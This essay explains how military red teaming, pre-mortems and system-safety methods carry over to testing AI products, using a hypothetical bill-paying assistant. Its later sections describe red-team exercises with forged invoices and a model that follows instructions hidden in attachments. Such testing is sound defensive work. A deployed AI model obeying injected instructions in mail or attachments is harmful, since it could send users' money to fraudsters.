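# Military planning and safety-engineering methods in AI risk management

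## Military planning, system safety and the civilian AI product

Military planning and system safety are both ways of preparing for danger. Staff officers developed military planning to prepare operations against an enemy. Engineers developed system safety, mostly during the Cold War, to prevent accidents that could destroy missiles and spacecraft and kill people nearby. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and governments that oversee them, now borrow from both. The methods they take from military planning include red teaming (asking an independent group to challenge a plan or system), wargames (simulated conflicts in which the players' decisions change what happens next) and contingency plans. Those they take from system safety include hazard analysis (a systematic search for states of a system that can lead to harm) and the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that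 a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting).

Military planning methods test decisions against an opponent and against uncertainty, while system-safety methods identify ways a machine can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Companies that sell AI products to the public have reason to use both, because fraudsters will attack the products and the products will also fail without being attacked.

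### Planning against an opponent

Military planning developed around a commander, who has a mission and answers for it, and a staff, which works out ways to accomplish it and what might get in the way. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), a manual for units large enough to have a staff, divides the work into six steps. Planners first frame the problem by establishing what the command must accomplish, when, where and, above all, why. They draft several courses of action, then play each one against an enemy in a wargame and write down the flaws. The commander compares the results and picks a course or assembles a new one using lessons from the wargame. The staff turns that decision into orders. The last step is a round of briefings and rehearsals, because at first only the small group that wrote the order understands it well.

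General Douglas MacArthur's 1950 landing at Inchon, in the Korean War, illustrates the commander's role in deciding which risks to accept. His staff developed several options, and Inchon offered the greatest strategic advantage but also the greatest operational risk. MacArthur accepted the risk, and his staff then worked to reduce it, partly by using a discarded plan to land at Kunsan as a deception. Commanders "own risk", as the U.S. Marine Corps puts it, and in war they may have to embrace it to gain an advantage, whereas safety programmes at a peacetime base rightly concentrate on reducing it.

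Military planning problems are unusual because they involve an opponent. In an earlier statement of its planning doctrine, the U.S. Marine Corps (1997) describes war as a clash between independent wills and contrasts it with engineering, whose problems are one-sided. An enemy who learns of a plan responds to it, so the problem changes while the staff is still solving it. Planning should therefore be judged by how well it lets a force adapt when the forecast fails, rather than by whether the forecast was correct.

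Forecasts can fail quickly. *MCDP 5*, the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 doctrine, cites in its notes a 1994 study of US Army divisions and brigades. Their plans lasted only about 65 percent as long as the planners intended, and about 58 percent of a plan's elements survived for the intended period. One study of one army is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the results are consistent with the doctrine's advice not to plan too far ahead, respond to uncertainty by adding more and more detail, or script the enemy's moves.

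### Engineering against accidents

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces system safety to the US Air Force's discovery that missiles could blow up without enemy action. Between 1952 and 1966, the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people, and it put most of the blame on pilots. The new intercontinental missiles had no pilots, but four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet entering service.

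An elevator caused one silo accident of that period. Its designers had calculated the counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, but nobody had considered that if the missile wasn't fired, the crew would have to lower it still full of fuel. The first time a crew did this, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet and the missile fell. The accident left a hole about 100 feet across where the silo had been 40 feet across.

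On these projects each designer, manager and engineer had looked after the safety of a single part, so problems where the parts met went unnoticed. The standard remedy at the time was "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash, correcting its cause and flying again. Leveson says this works for airliners because their designs change slowly and old lessons stay relevant. For a nuclear missile, even one accident is unacceptable, and the technology was too new for anyone to have learned much from earlier ones. The Air Force therefore began requiring contractors to look for hazards during design, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system-safety programme written into its contract.

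The central idea of that programme is that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, meaning how often it does what its specification requires. But according to *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013), calling the valve "safe" means nothing until one knows what it connects to. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every component worked as specified. The failure came from the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines, so making each part more reliable would not have saved the craft.

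Nuclear power began from the same starting point but took a different approach. Reactor designers changed their technology slowly and put several barriers between the fuel and the public. An accident then requires a disturbance, a failed protection system and a failed physical barrier. If each has a one in a hundred chance and the three are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. This result depends on independence, which was justified because the barriers worked on different physical principles. Leveson points out that replacing physical devices with software removes that justification. She is wary of such calculations in general because they tend to leave out design errors and bad management, for which nobody has a probability.

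"Safety" in this tradition means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI developers often use the word for something else, such as steering a model toward human intentions. Both are committed critics of the industry, but the ambiguity is real and will confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

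### Threat, hazard, risk and residual risk

The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS 2010) defines a hazard broadly as any source or cause of harm, and distinguishes it from a threat, which has a target. Safety engineers use a more specific definition. The US military's safety standard, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines a hazard as an existing or possible condition that could lead to an accident that kills, injures or sickens people or damages property or the environment. This definition suits software better because it directs attention to the state a system is in before anything bad has happened. For example, a fuelled missile hanging from an elevator that is too weak to hold it is a hazard even if it has not fallen.

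Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI and concludes that the capability measurements developers mostly publish are not enough to estimate risk. A capability is a source of risk, and its score is one input to an estimate, but the score does not measure how likely or how severe the harm would be.

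DHS illustrates the arithmetic with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. A facility can suffer damage from a natural disaster, with probability 0.2, or from an attack. The attack succeeds only if somebody attempts it (0.05), the guards fail to stop it (0.1) and the security equipment fails as well (0.3). Its probability is

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0015$$

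and the probability of damage from either cause is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.0015) = 0.2012$$

Almost all of the risk comes from the natural disaster. But unlike the other three figures, the 0.05 probability of an attempted attack can change in response to the defenses. A tornado does not change its path because a facility has hired guards; DHS calls such risks non-adaptive. An attacker may give up, switch to an easier target, or try far more often after learning where the gap is. If an attempt became certain, the attack term would rise twentyfold, to 0.03, even though the guards and equipment were as good as before. Hazard analysis can find the gap, but guessing what an opponent will do about it requires thinking like the opponent, which is the purpose of the planners' methods.

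Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the DHS example, a site adds patrols that make trespassing less likely, but its outside doors are still unlocked. Someone then has to accept or refuse the remaining risk, and in a military operation that person is the commander. For technologies that expose the public to risk, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and representatives of society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision. Their main concern is AI in weapons and national infrastructure, where the stakes are far higher than in consumer apps, but consumer apps also expose people to risks that someone else accepted for them.

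### The civilian AI product and the people around it

A civilian AI product is an AI system offered to the public or to ordinary businesses, rather than built for a military mission. Usually a model developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, and another company builds a product on it. The second company writes the model's instructions, connects it to tools and data, sets its limits and deals with customers. Sometimes one company does both jobs. The user installs the product and gives it permissions. The product also affects third parties who never chose it, such as people whose messages it processes or whose money it handles.

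Knowledge of an AI product and control over it are divided among the developer, the firm that rents the model and the user. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that a customer has connected it to a bank account. The firm knows about the bank account but cannot inspect the training, and the user sees only the interface. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions in the earliest stages of a project, so the developer has already made many of them by the time a firm rents the model.

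An evaluation of the model alone reveals little about the safety of a product that uses it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most adversarial testing of AI concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. Some properties of a model, such as detailed knowledge of how to make poisons, do matter in nearly every product that contains it. But the risk of most everyday harms depends heavily on whether the model can only write text or can also move money.

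### The bill-paying assistant

A hypothetical product of the second sort is the bill-paying assistant, a phone app that reads a user's e-mail, recognises bills and pays them from a linked bank account. The small firm that sells it rents the app's language model from a large developer. The firm has 100,000 customers, most of them ordinary households. Some are elderly people whose children set the app up for them, and a few run small businesses from the same inbox. The app has the following permissions.

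| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read e-mail and attachments | The whole inbox, at any time |
| Pay someone on the user's approved list | Without asking, up to $200 a bill and $1,000 a month |
| Pay a new payee, a changed account number or a larger sum | Only after the user confirms on the phone |
| Send e-mail, borrow money or change its own limits | Never |

The firm has also added a filter that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions to the model, and a log that links every payment to the message that prompted it. Users can pause the app, and the firm can stop payments for all customers at once. However, payments reach the payee within minutes, and the firm cannot reverse them.

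The obvious threat is a fraudster who emails an invoice in the landlord's name with a new account number. The app asks for confirmation, as it should, but a user who has tapped "yes" forty times that year may tap it again without checking.

The app can also cause a loss without any fraud. Suppose a plumber on the approved list sends a bill for $150 and, a week later, a reminder with a different reference number. The app treats them as two bills and pays both. Every safeguard works as specified, because each payment is under the limit and goes to an approved payee. But the user's rent payment then bounces, and the landlord, a third party, has to wait for the money. The hazard existed before the plumber sent the bill, because the app could pay in response to a message without being able to check whether the debt was still open.

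To illustrate with invented figures, if each customer receives ten bills a month, the app handles a million. An error rate of one bill in 10,000 would look respectable in a product test, but it would mean 100 wrong payments a month. If the app made them all without asking, they would total at most $20,000. That total doesn't show how the loss is distributed. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's distinction between ways of valuing harm. One of these counts a year of disability for one person as worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. By the same reasoning, it is worse for one pensioner to confirm a fraudulent payment of $20,000 than for 100 households to lose $200 each.

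The residual risk depends on details that the firm might not think to check. For example, if the mail filter runs on the same rented model as the part that reads the bills, a message that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too. The firm then cannot estimate the chance of both failing by multiplying their failure rates, as a reactor designer would with separate barriers.

### What a borrowed method takes for granted

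The designers of the silo elevator chose its counterweights on the assumption that a raised missile would not be lowered again, which was false on most days of the year. A method borrowed from another setting can carry a similar assumption with it. The motto of the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) is "designing the safest possible systems consistent with mission requirements and cost effectiveness", and Mehringer, in *System safety from discipline perspective*, likewise defines the Air Force's aim as acceptable risk within limits of effectiveness, time and cost. Both assume a mission and an authority entitled to decide how much danger the mission is worth. Engineers who analyse a missile can also consult its drawings, but Touzet and colleagues point out that an AI model has no such blueprint, because developers fit its internal structure to data instead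 of specifying it by hand. Anyone who borrows a method should therefore identify its assumptions and check whether they hold for a civilian product, such as an app that pays the gas bill from a stranger's phone.

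## Red teaming as a way to challenge a plan

In the armed forces, red teaming means having people who did not write a plan look for what is wrong with it. The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to improve a decision or a product. It can be applied to an invasion plan or to an administrative one, such as a plan for a new payroll system. In the AI industry, red teaming usually means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, but military red teaming does not have to involve attacking anything.

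### Red teams, red cells and the red team mindset

A red team is a group that an organisation forms to analyse and challenge its plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. Members of a red cell take on the viewpoint of an adversary or another important stakeholder, and they may act as the enemy in a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people often confuse the two. At the firm that sells the bill-paying assistant, a red team would ask whether the evidence justifies launching the app with its present limits. A red cell might be two people who spend a day thinking like invoice fraudsters, or like a landlord whose tenant's rent payment has bounced.

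The two groups also need different information. A red team has to see the evidence behind the plan. A red cell should know a great deal about the adversary and, ideally, nothing about the home side's private intentions, since a real enemy wouldn't know them. The ministry therefore suggests putting the cell in a separate building or office.

The third edition introduces the "red team mindset", a habit of applying quick techniques to one's own everyday work. The ministry admits that this is very close to ordinary critical thinking. In one technique, everyone at a meeting speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. The ministry introduced the mindset because formal red teams take time and staff that many units don't have. But its definition of red teaming includes the word "independent", and people who review their own work give up most of that independence.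 The ministry acknowledges this problem with devil's advocacy, the practice of arguing that a plan will fail. It says that planners find this hard to do to their own plan and that a colleague who had little part in the plan should do it.

### Where the practice came from

The "red" in red teaming comes from American Cold War simulations, in which the red side played the Soviet Union. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning signs, but its analysts had explained them away because they were committed to a theory that Egypt would not fight until it could counter Israel's air force. After an official inquiry, the intelligence directorate set up a small, permanent review unit to act as a red team. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence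 Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the analysts' work, write papers that argue for the opposite assessment, and send them straight to the director and to the country's main decision-makers.

The real unit is a standing staff that reads the intelligence and builds a case from it. Kuperwasser does not describe the rule many people know from the 2013 film *World War Z*, in which an Israeli official explains that if nine advisers agree, the tenth must disagree, however improbable the alternative. A permanent office for dissent does not guarantee that anyone will act on its work. The unit existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel again.

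In 2004 the US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train officers as red team members. The UK Ministry of Defence published the first edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook* in 2010. Six years later, the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War reported that the British government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty and that its preparations for the war were "wholly inadequate". The ministry responded with *The Good Operation* (2018), a guide for officials who plan operations, and the 2021 edition of the handbook opens with the inquiry's findings.

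In its handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence says there is a strong argument that red teaming could have improved the analysis of the case for war. That may be right, but the handbook also describes government officials pressing the intelligence agencies to find evidence of weapons, and a red team that answered to those officials would have felt the same pressure.

### Checking the assumptions

In an assumptions check, a reader marks every assumption stated in a written plan and then looks for unstated ones. Words such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown" often signal an unstated assumption. For each assumption, the reader asks how valid it is and what would happen to the plan if it were false. A formal red team with more time also asks what evidence supports the assumption, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what could make it fail. The team then rates each assumption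 as supported, caveated or unsupported, and the planners have to re-examine the unsupported ones and adjust the plan.

Suppose the launch plan for the bill-paying assistant includes the sentence "Users will generally notice a changed account number before they confirm." This assumption is important because the user's confirmation is the last barrier between a forged invoice and a payment that the firm can't reverse. If the firm has tried the screen only on its own staff, who knew what to look for, the assumption is unsupported. The firm could test it cheaply by recruiting volunteers, altering a few account numbers in their ordinary bills, and counting how many of the altered bills they approve. Assumption-based planning, which belongs with contingency planning, is a longer procedure based on the same idea.

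### Imagining that the plan has failed

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, proposed the pre-mortem in 2007 as a remedy for overconfidence. It uses hindsight bias, people's tendency to think an event was likely all along once they know it happened. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes how experts settle on a plan and then imagine that it has failed. Each expert thinks of reasons for the failure alone before the group shares them, so the first speaker doesn't steer everyone else.

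The UK Ministry of Defence adds a way to turn the reasons for failure into changes to the plan. The team defines what failure would look like and names its immediate causes, usually two to six. For each cause, the team asks what would have led to it, and keeps working backwards until it reaches an action or decision in the plan. It stops there because the decision-maker can change that step.

The team behind the bill-paying assistant imagines that, a year after launch, the bank has cut off the firm's access to customers' accounts because hundreds of customers lost money to fraudsters. Those customers had confirmed the payments themselves, because the warning about a changed account number looked exactly like the routine request to approve a large bill. The firm had used a single confirmation screen for every case to keep the app simple. That choice is in the launch plan, so the team stops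 there and changes it. The table summarizes this chain of causes and three others.

| Immediate cause of failure | Decision it leads back to | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers confirm payments to fraudsters | One confirmation screen for every case | Show the old and new account numbers together, and delay the first payment to a new one by a day |
| The app pays reminders as if they were new bills, and rents bounce | Paying approved payees without checking whether the debt is still open | Ask the user when a second bill from one payee arrives within a month |
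| The developer updates the rented model, and the new version misreads due dates | Accepting updates automatically | Run each new version on old bills before switching |
| The firm stops all payments during a fraud scare, and customers' insurance lapses | Building a stop button with no message to users | Send every user a list of the bills left unpaid |

In the last row, a safeguard causes the harm. The stop button's designer thinks of it as protection, and reviewers who checked only whether it worked would approve it. The team finds the problem in the pre-mortem because they start from an injured customer and work back. The pre-mortem doesn't provide probabilities, though, and the list depends on who takes part, so a team of four engineers might never think of the insurance.

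### Weighing competing explanations

Sometimes a team has to work out what is happening before it can judge a plan. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from gathering support for the explanation they already liked. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version, the team lists mutually exclusive explanations, then the important evidence, including expected evidence that is missing. In a grid, it marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies ranks first. The team also reports the weaker explanations, notes which items best distinguished between the explanations, and checks whether the ranking would change if one of those items were wrong.

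Suppose that during a trial forty users discover that the app has paid their water company twice.

| Evidence | A fraudster sent false bills | The app took reminders for new bills | The company billed twice by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both payments went to the company's real account | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The second message had a new reference number | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
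| The second message included the word "reminder" | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Water customers without the app report no second bill | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistencies** | **1** | **0** | **2** |

The app's own mistake ranks first among the three explanations. The grid also shows that the new reference number doesn't help to choose between them, although an engineer who suspected fraud from the start might have taken it as confirmation.

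The order of the other two explanations is less convincing. Fraud ranks above a billing mistake because it has one inconsistency against two, yet a fraudster has almost no reason to send money to the water company. Probabilities make the problem plain. Say, with invented figures, that the chance of both payments reaching the real account is 0.01 if a fraudster is at work and 1 if the company made a mistake. Let the chances of the "reminder" wording and of the silence from other customers be 0.8 and 0.9 under fraud, and 0.3 each under a billing mistake. The reference number is equally likely either way and drops out. If the items are independent once the explanation is fixed, the evidence as a whole has probability

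$$0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.0072$$

under fraud and

$$1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

under a billing mistake. The evidence therefore favours the mistake by 12.5 to one, the reverse of the order in the grid. The ministry allows a double cross for very damaging evidence, which helps a little. But the grid still has no column for how common fraud and billing mistakes were to begin with, and a sound estimate has to include that too.

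### What the experiments found

The ministry's handbook is a practical manual and reports no tests of these techniques. Psychologists have tested some of them, mostly in short exercises that are very different from the work of a general's staff or a product launch.

Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite a 30 percent gain from imagining failure. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), for example, describes it as an increase in people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes. The figure goes back to *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain imaginary events and examined the reasons they gave. People who treated the event as certain gave more reasons, while it made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. Because the events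 were imaginary, nobody could check whether the reasons were correct. The experiment supports telling people to assume that the plan definitely failed, but it doesn't show that projects that hold a pre-mortem fail less often.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem in conditions closer to its real use in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a swine flu outbreak and assigned each person to a pre-mortem, one of three other ways of criticising the plan, or a control group. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most, which is useful because planners are usually overconfident. But Klein, who invented the method, helped run the test, and lower confidence doesn't show that the plan itself got better.

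Devil's advocacy has a longer record. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had 120 business students work on a case in small groups. Judges rated the recommendations of groups with a devil's advocate higher than those of groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared an assigned advocate with someone who really held the minority view, and found that the real dissenter prompted more and better ideas. The ministry's advice to rotate the role among team members may therefore be second best. If someone at the firm believes that the app shouldn't launch, that person should make the case.

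The analysis of competing hypotheses, which intelligence agencies have taught for decades, has done worst. In a small early study, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced the influence of people's first opinions, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence work. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it on fifty professional analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Half had just been trained in the method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts had to estimate how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictitious tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The trained analysts were better at telling which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group.

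Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied how analysts use the method in practice and found that trained analysts skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The 2018 and 2019 papers come from one research group, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, the poor accuracy is about what one would expect from a method that counts inconsistencies without weighing them.

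Simple arithmetic did much better in the 2018 experiment. When Mandel and his co-authors adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to one and then averaged them across analysts, the mean error fell by 61 percent. A firm trying to explain double payments could still draw the grid to check that it hasn't missed an explanation. To judge how likely each explanation is, it would do better to ask several people separately and average their answers.

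### A sponsor who listens

Red teaming is wasted if the person in charge ignores the findings, so the UK Ministry of Defence begins with the sponsor, who sets the question, gives the team its authority and must be prepared to act on the answer. The sponsor for the bill-paying assistant must be able to postpone the launch, and a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice.

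The ministry recommends a team of four to eight, ideally six, that mixes specialists with intelligent outsiders who don't know the subject. At a small firm that could mean an engineer from another project, someone who answers customers' calls and a retired bank fraud investigator. The team's leader has to get the information the team needs, which may be hard because the developer of the model the firm rents holds many of the relevant test results and has no duty to share them.

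The ministry prefers to form a red team for each project, while Israel chose a permanent unit. A permanent unit already has access to documents and a channel to senior leaders, but its members may come to think like the rest of the organization. A temporary team brings a fresher view but has to argue for access to every document.

Planners often resent a red team, and an unscrupulous sponsor can use one to destroy a rival's proposal. The ministry warns most sharply against token red teaming, which leaves a flawed plan unchanged but makes everyone more confident in it, because the plan appears to have passed a test. A company that announces a review of its product without giving the reviewers time, access or the power to change the product has probably made matters worse.

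### The Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed red teams for civilian government. In its first report, published in July 2024, it recommended that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use them to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for the largest emergencies. The members would come from outside government and the Civil Service (*Inquiry Recommendations*).

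Before Covid-19 the UK government based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza, an assumption that an outsider might have questioned. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) includes this among the failures it describes. It recounts that the World Health Organization put two dangerous coronaviruses on its list of research priorities in 2017 and added "Disease X", a stand-in for an illness nobody had yet seen, in 2018. Officials also had warnings from their own exercises. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the first British case of SARS, pointed to the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes. The mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 then gave governments in the UK a false sense of security.

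This history only partly supports the case for red teams. An external team might well have asked what would happen if the next virus wasn't influenza. But the exercises had already produced good warnings that nobody acted on, and a red team's report could have been ignored too.

The UK Government replied in January 2025 that red teams were effective and promised a stronger central capability, but it did not commit to using outsiders. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called ministers "non-committal" on the point. Six months later the UK Government (2025) scheduled a pilot for autumn 2025, a full assessment for early 2026 and, by autumn 2026, a wider red-teaming service under the Government Office for Science that departments could use to test their risk planning.

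According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the government for the first time set up a dedicated function to red-team its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how ready it is for the worst plausible emergencies. The sessions covered all 23 capabilities the government would use in a response, and the Cabinet Office reports that it is now dealing with the systemic problems they revealed. The Cabinet Office does not say whether any of the challengers came from outside government.

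Scotland moved more slowly. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) progress report promised more trained red team members and a way to track when outsiders had challenged official plans. In January 2026 the Scottish Government was still working with the UK Government to develop its red-teaming capacity. Over the next six months it submitted closing reports on five recommendations, none of which concerned red teams.

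A separate scheme comes closer to what the inquiry wanted. The UK Government decided to convene panels of experts, each with a chair from outside government, to examine the plans for major risks, one at a time, by reading documents and interviewing officials. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025. The government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and what it did in response, unless security prevents it, but it has not promised to publish the red team's findings.

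## Red teaming AI models and products

AI red teaming is the attempt to provoke a model into bad behaviour. It needs a working model and usually produces a list of failures. A military red team can challenge a plan before anyone has built anything, and it may conclude that nothing should be built. The AI industry took the term from computer security, where it already had a narrower meaning than in the military.

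### From computer networks to language models

In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began asking independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues trace the practice through the "tiger teams" of the 1990s to the broader exercises that followed the attacks of September 2001, in which testers also tried to enter buildings and trick employees. A cyber red team still resembled a military red cell in that it imitated a particular kind of opponent and could test whether the defenders noticed and responded.

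Few AI researchers knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event yet. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports experts' complaint that attacking a system with prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also asked what exactly the term meant in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, given how heavily companies and regulators were relying on it.

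The term "AI red teaming" still has no settled meaning. *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, which excludes the in-house teams that many companies call red teams. At a December 2024 CSET workshop on AI testing, participants from academia, government and industry generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that it had no established best practices. People also often use the term for capability elicitation, which means finding out how much a model can do. This ambiguity affects how tests are run, because testers turn a model's safeguards off to measure its full ability but leave them on to test the safeguards themselves.

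The table compares a typical cyber exercise with a typical AI exercise, stage by stage.

| Stage | Cyber red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A named network or building, with a list of systems to leave alone | One version of a model, with a list of outputs it must not produce |
| Opponent | A particular kind of intruder with known methods | Often anybody who can type a prompt |
| Attack | Get in, move from machine to machine, stay unnoticed | Vary the prompts until the model misbehaves |
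| Defence | Security staff, whose response is part of the test | The model's training and its filters |
| Report | The route to the target and the warnings that staff missed | A list of failures, sorted by type |
| Repair | Patch the software, close an account, change a procedure | Retrain the model, add a filter or take away a permission |

Flaws are harder to fix in AI models than in conventional software. A programmer who finds the faulty line of code can usually correct it and show that the old attack no longer works. Retraining a model makes a bad response less likely, but the same response may return if someone rewords the request.

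Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied what AI red teams could learn from cyber red teams. According to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*, it found AI red teaming weak in threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), tooling and assessing the impact of failures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which several researchers from the same institute co-wrote, goes further and treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. This approach would restore the realistic opponent that red teaming lost when it was applied to chatbots, but it would help less with failures that need no attacker, such as the bill-paying assistant paying the plumber twice.

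### An exercise from scope to retest

Suppose the firm behind the bill-paying assistant wants to know whether a forged invoice can get the app to propose a payment to a fraudster. It first writes down the scope of the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* sets out the standard list that security testers use for this: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials the testers may use, the conditions for stopping, what to do if they come across real customer data, and how long to keep the evidence. The firm gives its testers fictional customers with inboxes, and a simulated bank that has no connection to a real one.

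The testers next define a failure before they look for any. In this case, a failure is a request for the user to approve a payment that no genuine creditor asked for. CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of the system alongside the guarded one, because otherwise testers can't tell whether a good result is due to the safeguard or to weak attacks. For the app, they would run the same forgeries with the mail filter switched off.

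People and software then share the work of attacking the system. A retired fraud investigator knows what a convincing invoice looks like, and a program can turn each of the investigator's ideas into dozens of variants and sort the results. Testers now also use AI models to run whole exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes running eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity jobs, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. A human team would need weeks to do that. But the auditor can share blind spots with the models it tests, particularly when they come from the same developer, so people still have to read a sample of the transcripts.

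After the first round the firm repairs its filter and tests again. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the app | Failures on the original 400 forgeries | Failures on 400 new forgeries | Genuine bills blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 120 | 118 | 0 |
| Original filter | 24 | 26 | 6 |
| Repaired filter | 2 | 17 | 31 |

The repair cuts failures on the original forgeries from 24 to 2, but failures on new ones fall only from 26 to 17, because the engineers had tuned the filter to the examples they had. The last column shows a more serious problem. The repaired filter would block about 31,000 genuine bills out of the app's million a month, up from 6,000, and some customers would pay late. A firm that retested only with its old forgeries would miss both problems.

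Majumdar and colleagues insist on this last stage, in which an organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, repairs it and checks that the repair hasn't caused new problems. They regard red teaming without this follow-up as a performance. The organisation also needs to record exactly which model, filter and settings each test used, so that if it later learns the filter was off during half the runs, it can work out which results to discard.

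All these results go out of date, because the large developer may update the rented model next month and fraudsters will change their invoices. CSET describes a red-team result as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns that people often mistake it for an assurance. A firm has to repeat the tests to know whether the results still hold.

### Testing more than the model

The exercise above would never reveal that the app was a bad idea. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to question the idea itself again, and propose working at two levels. Model-level red teaming looks for the limits of a model's abilities and for unexpected behaviour, which is close to what the industry does now. System-level red teaming covers the whole product through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

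At inception, a red team would ask whether the bill-paying assistant needs AI at all, since many customers could pay their regular bills by direct debit. At the design stage, it would ask how people will behave, including customers who have learned to tap "yes" without reading. At the data stage, it might find that the firm's sample bills all came from big utilities and none from, say, a plumber who writes invoices by hand. During development, it would examine the outside software libraries the app depends on.

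Later stages raise problems that are easy to overlook before launch. At deployment, the team would ask what happens to half-finished payments if the firm has to go back to an earlier version. During maintenance, it would check whether staff still read the alerts or have started to ignore them because most are false. At retirement, a customer who has relied on the app for three years may no longer know which bills it was paying. If the firm closes the app with a single e-mail, some of those bills will go unpaid.

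Testers at the two levels should also share their findings. If the model testers discover that the rented model often follows instructions hidden in attachments, the firm could improve the filter, or it could change the design so that the app doesn't open attachments from strangers. Only someone allowed to question the design will think of the second option.

Majumdar and colleagues offer no trial showing that companies using their proposal release safer products, and they caution that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. The proposal is also so broad that much of it is ordinary design review under another name, and a firm with a dozen employees could not manage all seven stages in depth. Such a firm would probably gain most from the inception and design stages, when its plans are still easy to change.

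### The testers and their employers

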